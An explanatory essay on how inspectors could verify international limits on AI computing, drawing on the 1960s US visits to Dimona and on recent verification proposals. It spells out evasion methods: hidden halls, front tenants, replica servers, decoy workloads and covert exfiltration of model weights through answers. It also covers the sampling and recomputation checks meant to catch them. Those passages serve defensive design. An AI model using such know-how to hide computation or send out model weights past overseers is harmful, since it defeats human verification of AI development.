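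A year later the hosts said that no more uranium concentrate had reached Dimona. The 1967 team admitted in its report to the Atomic Energy Commission that it could check this only by opening every container in the plant, and that it had "insufficient time" to do so. It believed the statement anyway. The team also asked to take smears, wipes that pick up traces of material from surfaces, but the hosts refused because the original terms ruled out instruments, photographs and sampling. If workers had carried traces upstairs, a smear might have revealed work in rooms the team never saw. Data-center inspectors have no such test, because accelerators leave no residue, so they have to find the room itself or the pipes and cables that supply it.

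A data center's host could mislead inspectors about what is physically there by leaving a hall out of its declaration, declaring that a hall belongs to another tenant, or showing equipment that is not what it seems.

### A hall left out of the declaration

Inspectors will miss an undeclared hall if they believe the host's list of rooms is complete. The best protection is to make their own list, based on the building itself. As-built drawings record a building as the contractors finished it, including any changes from the original plans. Comparing the building with these drawings, called design verification, works best during construction, when foundations and shafts are still visible.

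Drawings supplied by the host are part of its declaration, so inspectors need copies from somebody else, such as the contractor, or their own measurements. The contractor at Dimona was Saint-Gobain, and the 1967 team asked about it by name. The hosts answered that no French firm was designing a separation plant for Israel and that Saint-Gobain was doing nothing of that kind. This may have been literally true, because the plant was already finished. The company's files or staff could have settled the question, but the terms of the visits did not give the team access to either.

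Suppose the host of the invented facility keeps 10,000 accelerators, or 140 racks, in a hall it has not declared. If each rack and its share of the aisles take up 3 square meters, the hall covers 420 square meters, the area of a basketball court. Inspectors who measured the outside of the building and every room inside it would probably notice a gap that large, but only if the hall were on a floor they knew about. At Dimona the hidden floors were underground, so measuring the floors above ground would have revealed no gap.

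A hall below the floor still needs electricity and cooling. These racks would turn about 15 megawatts into heat. If water carries the heat away and warms by 10 degrees Celsius as it does so, the flow has to be

15,000,000 W ÷ (4,186 J/kg·°C × 10 °C) ≈ 358 kilograms a second,

or about 360 liters. At a speed of 2.5 meters a second, that takes a pipe about 43 centimeters across, and another to bring the water back. Inspectors would have trouble overlooking pipes of that size if they followed each one from the cooling equipment to the hall it serves, and did the same for the heavy power cables leaving the transformers. A pipe or cable that leads to no declared hall contradicts the declaration.

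Network cables are weaker evidence. An undeclared hall that worked with the declared ones would need thick bundles of fiber connecting them, but a hall that trained a model by itself could use an ordinary outside connection. Pipes and power cables might not reveal the hall either if it had its own cooling plant and electricity supply, much as the hidden plant at Dimona presumably had its own laboratory. Nothing in the declared building would then lead to the hall, and inspectors would have to rely on evidence from outside the building.

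Inspectors also need a rule for which doors to open, because a large site has many rooms. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, describe a precedent in START I, a treaty that reduced American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons. At certain facilities, inspectors from the other side were stationed around the clock and examined every vehicle and container large enough to hold an item the treaty limited. A single accelerator would fit in a suitcase, so under the same rule inspectors would have to open every cupboard in a data center. A more practical rule would cover any space that could hold, power and cool a useful number of racks.

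That number may be quite small. The room that the 1966 team thought too small for hot cells covered about 74 square meters, enough for some 25 racks and 1,800 accelerators. Those accelerators would need about 21 months for a run of 10^26 operations, so one such room is a fairly minor worry. But in *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues deliberately make pessimistic assumptions about what inspectors will face, including that developers will be able to train large models across separate data centers with minimal loss of efficiency. If so, six such rooms in different places could finish the run in about three and a half months, and the rule would have to cover rooms of that size.

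### A hall declared as another tenant's

Many data centers rent halls to several customers, so a locked door with another company's name on it is normal. Here the inspectors know that the hall exists, so the deception works only if they believe it contains nothing the agreement covers.

The hall's physical connections are better evidence than leases and invoices, which the host may have arranged. Racks of ordinary business servers often draw around 10 kilowatts or less, compared with 107 in the invented facility. If a hall that supposedly holds a hospital's records has 15 megawatts of power feeds and liquid cooling at every rack, the description is hard to believe. Network cables are also more useful here than in the search for an undeclared hall, because bundles of fast links between the supposed tenant's racks and the host's would suggest that the two halls work as one.

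These checks would not expose a front company that openly rents accelerators on the host's behalf. An agreement that caps chips can avoid this problem by counting every accelerator inside the site boundary, whoever owns or rents it. Inspectors then don't need to establish who is behind the tenant, though they still need access to the tenant's space. A limit on training runs is harder to check, because inspectors would have to know what the tenant's chips had been computing.

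Inspectors learn very little from the mere presence of genuine outsiders at a site, though they can learn something by questioning them privately. About 25 French technicians were at Dimona at the time of the 1965 visit, and all had left by the end of that year. The 1966 team counted their presence as evidence against any diversion of uranium, because the technicians knew the facilities intimately. But some of them may have known nothing of the hidden plant, and others may have been helping to build it.

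### Equipment that is not what it seems

Inspectors can also reach the right room but misidentify the equipment in it. A host that exceeds its cap might present accelerators as ordinary servers. A host that has moved accelerators to an undeclared hall might leave replicas behind so that the count at the declared site still matches its declaration.

American prosecutors have alleged that smugglers used replica servers on a large scale. In March 2026, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced charges against three men over the export of AI servers to China without a license (*Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*). According to the indictment, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from an American manufacturer in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use, and many of them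 went on to China. The defendants allegedly deceived the manufacturer's compliance staff by setting out thousands of "dummy" servers, which were non-working replicas, where the company was supposed to be storing the real ones. Some stood in a rented warehouse for an audit by the manufacturer in August 2025. Prosecutors allege that some of the same replicas were used again for an inspection by the US Department of Commerce, after one defendant and a broker had changed their labels and serial-number stickers. Surveillance cameras recorded those preparations.

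The case has not yet gone to trial. One defendant, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracies to defraud the United States and to obstruct justice. The Indian Express's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* attributes the account of the dummy servers to the indictment rather than to his plea. Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, has pleaded not guilty, and his trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027, according to Fortune (2026). Ruei-Tsang Chang was still a fugitive in October, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. Super Micro, widely believed to be the manufacturer, is not a defendant and says it is cooperating, according to The Straits Times' *US probes if Alice Huang helped smuggle Super Micro products*.

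If the allegations are true, a larger sample would not have helped the auditors much. With thousands of replicas in storage, they would have come across one almost immediately, and detecting it depended on how they tested it. Even tracing the serial number to the manufacturer would not have exposed a replica if somebody had moved a genuine sticker onto it, but switching the machine on would have. The prosecutors' announcement leaves open how closely either set of inspectors examined the servers, and whether the replicas deceived them.

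The 1966 team had better tests for the uranium. Used fuel in the storage pool gave off Cerenkov radiation, the blue glow that intense radioactivity produces in water, and the team took this as assurance that the fuel was real. It also did a "lift" test on part of the stock, apparently picking up pieces to feel whether they were heavy enough. Uranium is about two-thirds denser than lead, so most cheap imitations would feel too light.

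The equivalent test for an accelerator is to run a computation on it. Inspectors could have the operator disconnect a rack from the network, so that no other machine could supply the answer, and then run a short calculation that only the declared number of real accelerators could finish in time. This is fairly easy in a working hall, where a replica would also stand out because it stayed cold. Spares, new deliveries and machines awaiting disposal are harder to test because they are normally switched off and often in boxes, like the servers in the alleged scheme. An agreement could treat boxed accelerators as unverified until inspectors had seen them run. If inspectors suspect that accelerators are disguised as ordinary servers, they have to open the cases and look at the boards.

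### How many racks to test

When an inventory's total matches the records, the inventory can look more thoroughly checked than it was. The 1966 uranium balance agreed with the records to within 0.02 tonnes. But the team marked how it had checked each entry, and those marks show that it counted only about 9.5 of the 41 tonnes. It saw another 12.1 tonnes without counting them, 7.8 were inside the reactor, and it did not observe the remaining 11.6, which included waste and losses. Inspectors of a data center should likewise report how many racks they tested, how many they only saw, and how many they took from the host's list.

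Inspectors don't need to test every rack. By the earlier formula, if a fraction *f* of the racks are false, *n* random tests have a 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n* chance of finding at least one. The right sample size depends on how many missing accelerators would matter. The table assumes that each false rack stands in for a real one that the host is using elsewhere.

| False racks out of 1,400 | Accelerators elsewhere | Time they need for 10^26 operations | Chance that 60 racks include a false one | Racks to test for a 95% chance |
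|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 (10%) | 10,000 | About 4 months | 99.8% | 29 |
| 70 (5%) | 5,000 | About 7½ months | 95% | 59 |
| 14 (1%) | 1,000 | About 3 years | 45% | 299 |

The formula slightly understates the inspectors' chances because it allows them to pick the same rack twice. An exact calculation reduces the required sample from 299 racks to about 270. At 60 racks a day, detecting that 1,000 accelerators are missing would still take four or five days, which is probably not worthwhile if those accelerators would need three years to complete the run. Checking enough racks to detect 5,000 missing accelerators takes only a day.

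Sampling would also have helped the 1967 team, which wrote as though it had to open every container or none. If one container in twenty had held undeclared concentrate, opening 60 at random would have given the team about a 95 percent chance of finding some.

These figures assume that the host commits to its declaration before the inspectors choose racks, that nobody moves racks during the visit, and that inspectors recognize a false rack when they test one. If the test works only half the time and 5 percent of the racks are false, the chance of finding at least one by checking 60 racks drops to 1 − 0.975^60, or about 78 percent. If inspectors only read labels and every replica has a convincing one, the chance is zero however many racks they check.

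Sampling racks from the list cannot find racks that are missing from it, so a team with a week on site would probably do better to spend one day checking racks and the rest measuring floors and tracing pipes and cables.

### Secrets, tenants and managed access

A host that is complying with the agreement may still have good reasons to keep inspectors out of a room. Competitors would like to see its network design, its tenants have paid for privacy, and accurate drawings would help anybody planning sabotage. Such objections can defeat an inspection scheme. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected a proposed method of verifying the Biological Weapons Convention because of concerns about proprietary information. Harack and colleagues consider this conflict between transparency and security the central political challenge for some of the AI agreements they study.

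Israel raised a similar objection at Dimona, and it was probably sincere. Amos De-Shalit, the physicist who represented the prime minister during the 1966 visit, told the team that Israel would not accept IAEA inspections because Egypt could get the information from the agency's files in Vienna. The Israelis feared an Egyptian strike on the site and had put three fences around it, one of them electrified at a lethal voltage. But the same fear gave them a respectable reason for secrecy that also concealed the separation plant. When a host refuses entry on security grounds, inspectors can't tell from the refusal whether the secret is legitimate.

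As a compromise, the 1967 team asked whether Israel might accept safeguards if all plans and detailed data stayed in the country. De-Shalit seemed interested but gave no answer. This was an early version of managed access. At a data center, the host could keep the drawings in a locked room on site and cover screens and model names. In a tenant's hall, inspectors could count the racks, test a few of their own choosing with the tenant's staff present, and take away only the number of accelerators, without needing to learn what the tenant was computing.

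Managed access has to come with a right of entry, or the host can use it as a polite way to refuse. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides this right by barring member states from refusing a challenge inspection. An agreement on AI could also discourage refusal by counting any closed hall against the host's cap at full capacity. A closed hall with power feeds for 15 megawatts of IT power would count as 10,000 accelerators. A host whose tenant really was a hospital would then have a strong reason to let inspectors in.

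That remedy works for a cap on chips but not for limits on training runs or on use. The owner of a military hall might accept having it counted as 10,000 accelerators and still refuse to let anyone learn what they were computing. Harack and colleagues assume that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for sensitive purposes, and that future treaties might need to cover even those uses. They list keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible as a best practice, which would at least reduce the number of halls with this problem.

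Managed access also fails when the information offered in place of full access comes only from the host. A redacted drawing or a lease summary is another declaration, and inspectors would need an independent way to check it. Managed access also does not help with a room that inspectors do not know to ask about.

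## Workloads run for the inspectors

Inspectors who have found every hall and tested the accelerators inside still don't know what those accelerators compute. A host can exploit this with a decoy workload, a permitted computation that it runs or displays to hide another computation from inspectors. The decoy can be useful work. For example, a company might serve millions of users on most of its accelerators and show inspectors that service, while the rest train a forbidden model.

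Inspectors could confuse a decoy with an idle machine, a mislabeled job, or a job that the host has postponed until after the visit. They need different evidence to detect each of the four.

| Situation | What the accelerators do during the visit | What the host wants inspectors to believe | What would contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy workload | Permitted work, perhaps alongside forbidden work | The permitted work is all there is | Accelerator time that the declared work does not account for |
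| Idle machine | Nothing | The machine is a spare | Records of it working at other times |
| Mislabeled job | Forbidden work under a permitted name | The name is accurate | A repeat of part of the job that does not fit its description |
| Postponed job | Permitted work or nothing | No other job exists | Records from before and after the visit |

An idle machine does not necessarily mean the operator is hiding something, since any large facility has some machines waiting for repair or for work. A job postponed until after the visit is the hardest to catch during it, because even good tools can't detect a job that isn't running. To find it, inspectors need records that cover the weeks between visits.

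### Research as cover at Dimona

The research at Dimona was real, and the American visitors counted it as evidence of a peaceful purpose. The Atomic Energy Commission's report on the 1966 visit noted that the site had opened to scientists from the Weizmann Institute, a leading Israeli research center, and that U.S. government agencies were indirectly funding some of the projects. The cover letter to Congress mentioned "rather exotic physics experiments" at the reactor.

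The Atomic Energy Commission's 1967 team found more signs of civilian work. Israel had published a catalog of radioisotopes, radioactive materials used in medicine and industry. Fifteen Dimona scientists lectured at the university in Beersheba, and the site was training 26 students from a local technical school, with 30 more expected the next year. The team reported "no discernible evidence" that Israel was separating plutonium for weapons at the site or intended to.

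All of this could go on alongside a separation plant, because supplying isotopes and separating plutonium need different rooms and mostly different people. Running the reactor for any reason made plutonium, so the permitted work there even contributed to the forbidden work. The hosts said it produced 739 megawatt-days of heat during tests and staff training in the year from March 1965. At roughly one gram per megawatt-day, that made about 0.7 kilograms of plutonium.

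The visitors would have learned more by asking how much of the site's budget and staff went to research. The 1966 team thought research took possibly half of Dimona's $10 million budget. In 1967 the site employed about 1,200 people, about 160 of them technical staff. Its director, Joseph Tulipman, said he had tried to cut the non-scientific staff but the unions made it difficult. That may have been true, and a remote, heavily guarded site needs many guards, drivers and maintenance workers. But the separation plant was running by then, and its workers were presumably on the payroll under some job title. A list matching every employee to a job might have revealed a group with no declared work to do.

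The 1966 team did apply this reasoning to the reactor, which had run at only 7.8 percent of its capacity over the year. It wrote that if use was still low a year later, the next team should demand "very concrete evidence" of the reason. By 1967 use had reached about 29 percent, and that year's team accepted that the reactor had unused capacity because its running time depended mainly on what the experiments needed.

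The 1967 team also encouraged Israel to produce more of the evidence that had already misled the team. It suggested inviting foreign scientists to work at Dimona, to further support Israel's position that the site was only for research, and asked whether Israel should publicize the work there. De-Shalit told Tulipman that a larger public relations effort might help.

Research also took up the visitors' time. Kintner told Cohen and Miller that his teams traveled as technical experts advising Israel on its whole scientific program. They toured universities and spent a day at another nuclear laboratory, partly to maintain that cover and partly because weapons work might have been going on there. They had one day at Dimona on each visit and spent part of it questioning laboratory staff, who told Kintner more about biology than he needed to know.

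Kintner also recalled the film of used fuel leaving for France, a permitted activity that the team had not witnessed. Even a genuine film would have shown only that some of the fuel left, and the team needed to know whether all of it did. In 1967 the storage pool held 9.58 tonnes of used fuel containing about 5.1 kilograms of plutonium, and that year's team urged Washington to witness the shipment or confirm it some other way. Observers could have counted the fuel pieces at the port and again in France, then compared the total with the contents of the pool. At a data center, a log or screen recording that the host plays back has the same weakness as the film.

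### What inspectors can see on the day

Inspectors who walk through a running data hall learn very little about the computation. Shavit (2023) pointed out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that training a beneficial model and training one for criminal misuse require the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. Seeing a list of jobs on the operator's screen doesn't help much more, because the operator controls the software that produces the list, which makes it another declaration by the operator.

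Israel may have done something similar at Dimona. Cohen and Miller told Kintner that the reported false control room showed a reactor power of about 25 megawatts when the real power was well above that. Kintner replied that nobody could fake the blue glow of the fuel in the pool. His objection has merit, because used fuel carries a physical record of how the reactor has run. Between the visits of 1965 and 1966, the declared average exposure of the fuel rose from 211 to 433 megawatt-days per tonne. To make the fuel match a different history, an operator would have to irradiate it for months or replace it.

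Accelerators keep no comparable record. Their working memory loses its contents when the next job overwrites it or the power goes off. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) puts the connections between AI servers at around 100 gigabytes a second, so a one-terabyte model would cross one in ten seconds. Starting the software takes longer, so a host would probably need minutes to replace one job with another. This is its conversion time, the time it needs to make a forbidden activity look like a permitted one. Even an inspector who arrived unannounced would probably take longer to get from the gate to the racks, so inspectors need evidence created while the work was running.

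### Recording the work and repeating samples of it

Under the main proposal for getting that evidence, the operator commits to a record before learning which parts inspectors will examine. The proposal has five steps.

1. As a job runs, the operator saves what someone would need to repeat it: the model, data, program, settings and intermediate results. It computes a hash of each saved piece, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters the piece but does not reveal its contents. Inspectors receive the hashes immediately, and the operator keeps the data.
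2. Weeks or months later, inspectors choose some of the hashes at random.
3. The operator loads the corresponding data onto machines that both sides trust. If the data produce the same hashes as before, the operator has not changed them since.
4. Those machines repeat the selected work. For a training run, they start from one saved copy of the model, called a checkpoint, and train until the next. For a service, they give the model a recorded request and compare the answers.
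5. Inspectors add up the accelerator time that the verified work required and compare it with the time the facility had available.

Without the fifth step, the check would confirm only that some permitted work took place, which was also the flaw in the Dimona findings. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes the final argument a data center's operator would have to make, that too few chip-hours remain unverified to allow a violation.

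The invented facility of 100,000 accelerators performs about 3.2 × 10^27 operations in a year. A forbidden run of 10^26 operations would take about 3.2 percent of that, so inspectors have to account for nearly 97 percent of the accelerator time to rule one out. If they verified a genuine service on 90 percent of the accelerators, the rest could still complete three such runs a year. Accelerators are easier to inspect than the Dimona reactor in one respect, because time spent on one job is generally not available for another, whereas the reactor made plutonium during its experiments.

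To balance its accounts, a host would have to cover the missing 3.2 percent with false records. If each record represents the same amount of computing, inspectors who checked about 92 records at random would have a 95 percent chance of picking at least one false record. The number of samples needed depends on the fraction of false records, not on the size of the facility.

Repeating a sample of training could take a lot of computing. Suppose a run of 10^26 operations has 1,000 evenly spaced checkpoints, and the trusted machines contain 1,000 accelerators like those in the facility. Each segment between checkpoints is 10^23 operations, which the trusted machines would repeat in about 28 hours, so repeating 92 segments would take three and a half months. With 10,000 checkpoints, repeating 92 segments would take about eleven days. The operator would have to store ten times as many copies of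 the model, but storage is cheap compared with 100,000 accelerators.

Inspectors also have to estimate how long the declared work should have taken. Baker and colleagues suggest dividing the number of operations in the declared work by the fastest rate that well-written software could achieve on the same chips. If each accelerator in the invented facility has a theoretical peak of 2 × 10^15 operations a second and good software reaches half of that, a run of 10^26 operations would take just under twelve days. If the host reports that it took twenty, the other eight days are unexplained, and they are long enough for about 7 × 10^25 more operations.

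But slow work does not prove cheating. If an honest host's software reached only 40 percent of the peak, the run would take fourteen and a half days and leave almost three days unexplained. Baker and colleagues report that use of a chip's capacity ranges from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the job and how well engineers have adapted it to the hardware. They suggest inspectors could help a host reach the expected efficiency, possibly with compensation. Without such help, the margin of error could easily exceed the 3.2 percent that matters.

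### From the 2023 proposal to the 2026 design

Shavit wanted to create the record on the accelerators. At random moments, each chip's firmware, the basic software that controls it, would save the part of the model in the chip's memory and store a hash of it. The developer would keep a "training transcript" of the data, settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would examine randomly chosen chips for tampering, read their hashes, and ask for the transcript of the run that produced each hash.

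He calculated how many chips inspectors would need to examine. An owner of 100,000 accelerators as fast as those in the invented facility would save a snapshot from each about every ten days. For a limit of 1.27 × 10^26 operations, examining about 60 chips a year would give a 90 percent chance of catching a run that reached twice the limit. The calculation uses twice the limit because a snapshot taken before a run passes the limit doesn't prove a violation. Monitoring 10 million chips worldwide for runs of around 10^25 operations would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The world probably has more than 10 million chips now, since Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-center GPUs in 2023 alone.

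Shavit acknowledged that his design had several unsolved problems. Many chips already in use lacked the security features it needed. He also accepted that an owner with unlimited physical access could defeat those features, so the design required inspectors to examine the chips in person.

Two years later, Baker and colleagues proposed six largely independent layers of verification to reduce the dependence on any one device. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that record data passing between them, and external sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer, fully developed, could verify compliance by itself. The human layers are useful against decoys because large AI projects tend to involve hundreds of people, and any engineer who alters a permitted job to hide another one knows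 about the deception.

Baker and colleagues also extended recomputation from training to serving users and to work outside AI, such as physics simulations. In their version, repeating the declared work must give approximately the claimed result, and it must be impractical to produce such a declaration without having done the work. The second requirement is harder. Experiments support some methods for it, such as making the operator train on its data in a verifiably random order, but Baker and colleagues describe the experimental testing so far as limited. They expect that hosts will be able to get around the technical layers until research has made substantial progress.

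Harack and colleagues also judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify rules on data-center computations, but could after about five years of serious effort. One scheme they describe needs special-purpose verification hardware inside data centers and a separate data center, checked by both sides, where they can repeat work confidentially. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls such mutually trusted computing "a tall order". *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) instead proposes that processors attached to the accelerators issue "receipts" for the data they handled. Inspectors could combine these receipts into a history of how a model was made.

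*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes moving the record to the edge of the data center, where devices that both sides can monitor would hash everything that enters or leaves. Inspectors could later challenge any hash, and the operator would have to show that declared work produced the data behind it. By the paper's calculation, if 0.1 percent of the operator's records were false, 3,200 random challenges would have a 96 percent chance of exposing the operator.

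This design is easier to add to an existing facility than new accelerators would be, but it aims only to keep the results of undeclared work from leaving the data center unnoticed. It does not directly prevent the work. Cankaya and colleagues designed it mainly for models that are serving users, where requests and answers constantly cross the data center's boundary. A training run, however, can continue for weeks without sending anything out.

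They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, with the parts costing less than the labor. That estimate doesn't cover equipping a large data center. Their software simulation processed about 39 megabits a second, while a typical connection at the edge of a data center carries 100 gigabits, roughly 2,500 times as much. Similar equipment built by others has handled traffic at full speed, so engineering work may close the gap, but nobody has tested the complete system.

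### Inexact results

Repeating a computation on an accelerator may not give exactly the same result. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Accelerators often vary the order to run faster. A segment of training that originally ran on 100,000 accelerators may also combine its numbers differently when rerun on 1,000.

Exact repetition looks achievable for models serving users. Baker and colleagues identify six obstacles and a fairly simple remedy for each, such as recording the random choices in a model's answers and rerunning whole batches of requests. Cankaya and colleagues add that many fast systems already give identical results if the hardware, software and batch size stay the same. In 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released software intended to give identical results for a large commercial model with little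 loss of speed.

Until inspectors can require exact matches, they have to tolerate small differences, and a host could exploit that tolerance or invent records to fit it. Cankaya and colleagues estimate how much this matters using a test by Rinberg and colleagues on Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model. Checking the model's answers cut the hidden information they could carry by a factor of more than 200, to about 0.1 bits per token (a word or part of one). But 200,000 GPUs each producing 2,000 tokens a second could still carry about 40 megabits of hidden information a second, enough for the host to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case in which the host controls every answer and runs all its GPUs at full output, but Cankaya and colleagues consider it by far the largest remaining gap in their design.

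### Secret work and unrecorded accelerators

To repeat the work, the trusted machines need the model and its data, which are among an AI company's most valuable secrets. The usual solution is to let the host supervise everything that leaves the trusted machines, so that inspectors learn little beyond whether a sample passed. This also protects users' requests during the check, but the operator must still store them beforehand, and some AI companies promise certain customers that they will retain nothing. Baker and colleagues suggest exempting customers with small amounts of data and checking a few of them to confirm that the amounts are small, though they concede this would make the result less precise.

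Exemptions also reduce how much other work can go unexplained. In the invented facility, if a military customer that refused any recomputation occupied more than about 3,200 accelerators, its share alone would provide enough computing time for a forbidden run of 10^26 operations in a year. The parties could agree to count all of the customer's time as a possible violation, much as they could count a closed hall at full capacity.

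Accelerators outside the recording system are not covered. Shavit accepted that some chips would need an exemption until inspectors could tell AI training from other work, and Cankaya and colleagues leave hidden accelerators to other safeguards.

### Telling training from serving users

If inspectors could tell from the outside what kind of job a group of accelerators was running, they would need to repeat much less of the job. To do this, they could use workload classification, which means comparing the declared work with how the chips behave, such as whether they run in sync or their activity rises and falls with user demand.

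Identifying a workload without recomputing it is not very dependable. Shavit found no straightforward way to distinguish training from other heavy computing, such as climate modeling. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that many methods short of recomputation will be hard to make reliable against a host that is trying to defeat them, especially as training becomes more efficient and spreads across more sites.

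The boundary between training and serving users is also becoming less clear for honest hosts. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and learns from the ones that score well. Much of this training is the same computation as serving users. An agreement that limits training would have to specify whether producing those answers counts toward the limit. If it does, inspectors need to know what happened to the answers afterward, which they can't determine from a pattern of activity. Classification is therefore probably better for choosing extra records to recompute, alongside the random sample, than for clearing a facility.

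## Power and cooling records supplied by the host

Accelerators draw electricity and give off heat whatever they are computing, so a facility's power use limits how much computing it can do. Inspectors who can't identify a workload can therefore still estimate how large it could be. They usually rely on the host's logs, which are the host's account of readings that its own equipment took earlier. A measurement is a reading that inspectors take themselves or get from a device they have good reason to trust, so figures copied from a log don't count as measurements, even if they are accurate.

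### The reactor's logs

American estimates of Dimona's plutonium depended on the hosts' logs of the reactor's heat output, measured in megawatt-days (one megawatt sustained for one day). The 1965 team's estimate implied roughly one gram of plutonium per megawatt-day. In *Plutonium and Tritium Production in Israel's Dimona Reactor, 1964–2020* (2021), Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin calculated about 0.98 grams for the original fuel.

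The estimate of 0.7 kilograms for the year from March 1965 depends entirely on the hosts' log, which recorded the reactor's use as 7.8 percent of capacity. The estimate would change greatly if the log was false.

| How the reactor ran that year | Heat produced | Plutonium |
|---|---|---|
| As the hosts reported | 739 megawatt-days | 0.7 kg |
| 26 megawatts for 270 days | 7,020 megawatt-days | 6.9 kg |
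| 39 megawatts for 270 days | 10,530 megawatt-days | 10.3 kg |

The last row shows what Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin assume for a typical early year. It gives 14 times as much plutonium as the hosts' figure, enough for two weapons at their assumed 5 kilograms each. Most of the difference comes from running time. The hosts' 739 megawatt-days equals only 28 days at 26 megawatts, so running for 270 days increases the output more than ninefold. Raising the power from 26 to 39 megawatts increases it by half.

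Visitors who came for one day could not check how long the reactor had run. A note in the Atomic Energy Commission's 1966 report suggests that it was at its full 26 megawatts when the team saw it, but the team had to rely on the hosts' account of the previous twelve months. It is not known whether that account was false. The hosts said that repairs and alterations had taken up much of the year, which is believable for a new reactor. The 270 days are an assumption rather than evidence about 1965.

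In January 1965 the hosts reported a total of 1,639 megawatt-days and an average fuel exposure of 211 megawatt-days per tonne. These figures agree closely, since multiplying the exposure by the 7.81 tonnes of uranium in the reactor gives 1,648 megawatt-days. Comparing them catches careless mistakes, but it doesn't show that the reactor ran as reported, because the hosts could have calculated one figure from the other.

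One plutonium figure in the 1967 report doesn't match the reactor operation that the hosts declared. The team reported about 6 kilograms of plutonium in the reactor and another 5.1 kilograms in the storage pool. But the reactor's declared operation up to that visit totals roughly 6,300 megawatt-days, enough to produce only about 6.2 kilograms. The 6 is most likely a misprint for 0.6, which would bring the total to 5.7 kilograms. If the 6 was correct, the reactor had run nearly twice as much as the hosts said. The team did not comment on the mismatch, although simple arithmetic would have revealed it.

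Low reported use also left room for undeclared fuel, so the 1966 team worried about the missing Argentine uranium. A reactor making weapons-grade plutonium at 39 megawatts would use about 27 tonnes of uranium a year, so the 80 to 100 tonnes of Argentine concentrate could have supplied it for about three years.

### Three cooling circuits

In 1964 the hosts told the U.S. inspection team that the Dimona reactor had three cooling circuits, each able to remove about 13 megawatts. Two circuits accounted for the declared 26 megawatts, and the third was a spare. The hosts said that running all three together was not feasible because the pressure would lift the fuel out of place. When a team member suggested that design changes could fix this, they replied only that the flow was already pretty high. The team wrote that the hosts' statement "may be true", but that fairly simple changes to the core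 and fuel would allow all three circuits to run. The reactor could then have reached 39 megawatts.

The team recorded enough detail to check the size of each circuit. For any coolant that stays liquid,

heat removed = mass flow × specific heat × temperature rise,

where the specific heat is the energy needed to warm one kilogram by one degree. Each circuit pumped 900 cubic meters of heavy water (water made with a heavier form of hydrogen) an hour, or about 275 kilograms a second, and the water warmed by 12 degrees. That gives

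275 kg/s × 4,200 J/kg·°C × 12 °C ≈ 13.9 megawatts,

close to the 13 the hosts had stated. The heat finally left through two outdoor cooling towers, designed for 15 megawatts each. Together they could handle two circuits with a little to spare, but on paper they were too small for three. A team that measured the water going to the towers and coming back could have tested the declared power without relying on the control room. By 1967, however, the hosts had ruled out instruments.

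That measurement would also have exposed the reported false control room, if it existed. Kintner told Cohen and Miller that the reactor was shut down when he visited, so live dials would have shown him little, though charts of its earlier operation could still have been false. He also thought the power level didn't matter much, because his team already believed there was enough plutonium for a bomb and was looking for a separation plant. But an analyst estimating how many bombs Israel could build would have needed to know the true power level.

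Published estimates of that power still vary widely, mostly for the years after the visits ended:

- The Institute for Science and International Security's *Israeli Military Stocks of Fissile Material as of Late 2003* (2004) puts it at about 40 megawatts at first and about 70 from the mid-1970s.
- The Wisconsin Project's *Israel Plutonium Production* gives a high-end case of 26 megawatts at first, 70 from 1970, and from 1977 enough to make 40 kilograms of plutonium a year.
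- Glaser and Miller (2011), in *Estimating Plutonium Production at Israel's Dimona Reactor*, considered scenarios of up to 140 megawatts, close to a figure of 150 attributed to Vanunu.
- The Institute for Science and International Security (2015) found the evidence for 150 megawatts insufficient and kept 70 as the maximum.
- Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin settled on 39 megawatts, then 71, then 86.

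Part of the disagreement comes from Vanunu's own account. The normal flow he gave for one stage of the separation plant works out to about 21 kilograms of plutonium a year, and the higher flows he also mentioned work out to about 36. Glaser, who co-wrote both papers, used the higher rate in 2011 and the lower one in 2021.

The cooling towers haven't settled whether the reactor's power was greatly increased. Satellite images from 1971 and 2021 show the same towers and no new ones, which skeptics cite as evidence against a large increase. Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin answer that Israel could have upgraded the equipment inside the towers or installed another cooling system, but they acknowledge that they assume such upgrades were possible. This is a large assumption because 86 megawatts is nearly three times the design capacity the hosts gave for the towers in 1964.

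### The heat balance of a data center

Because a data center's IT power leaves the halls as heat, its electrical and cooling figures have to match. If water carries away the invented facility's 150 megawatts and warms by 10 degrees, it has to flow at about 3,600 kilograms a second, ten times what the undeclared 15-megawatt hall would need. If inspectors found the same flow warming by 12 degrees, the water would be removing 180 megawatts, and the host would have to explain the extra 30.

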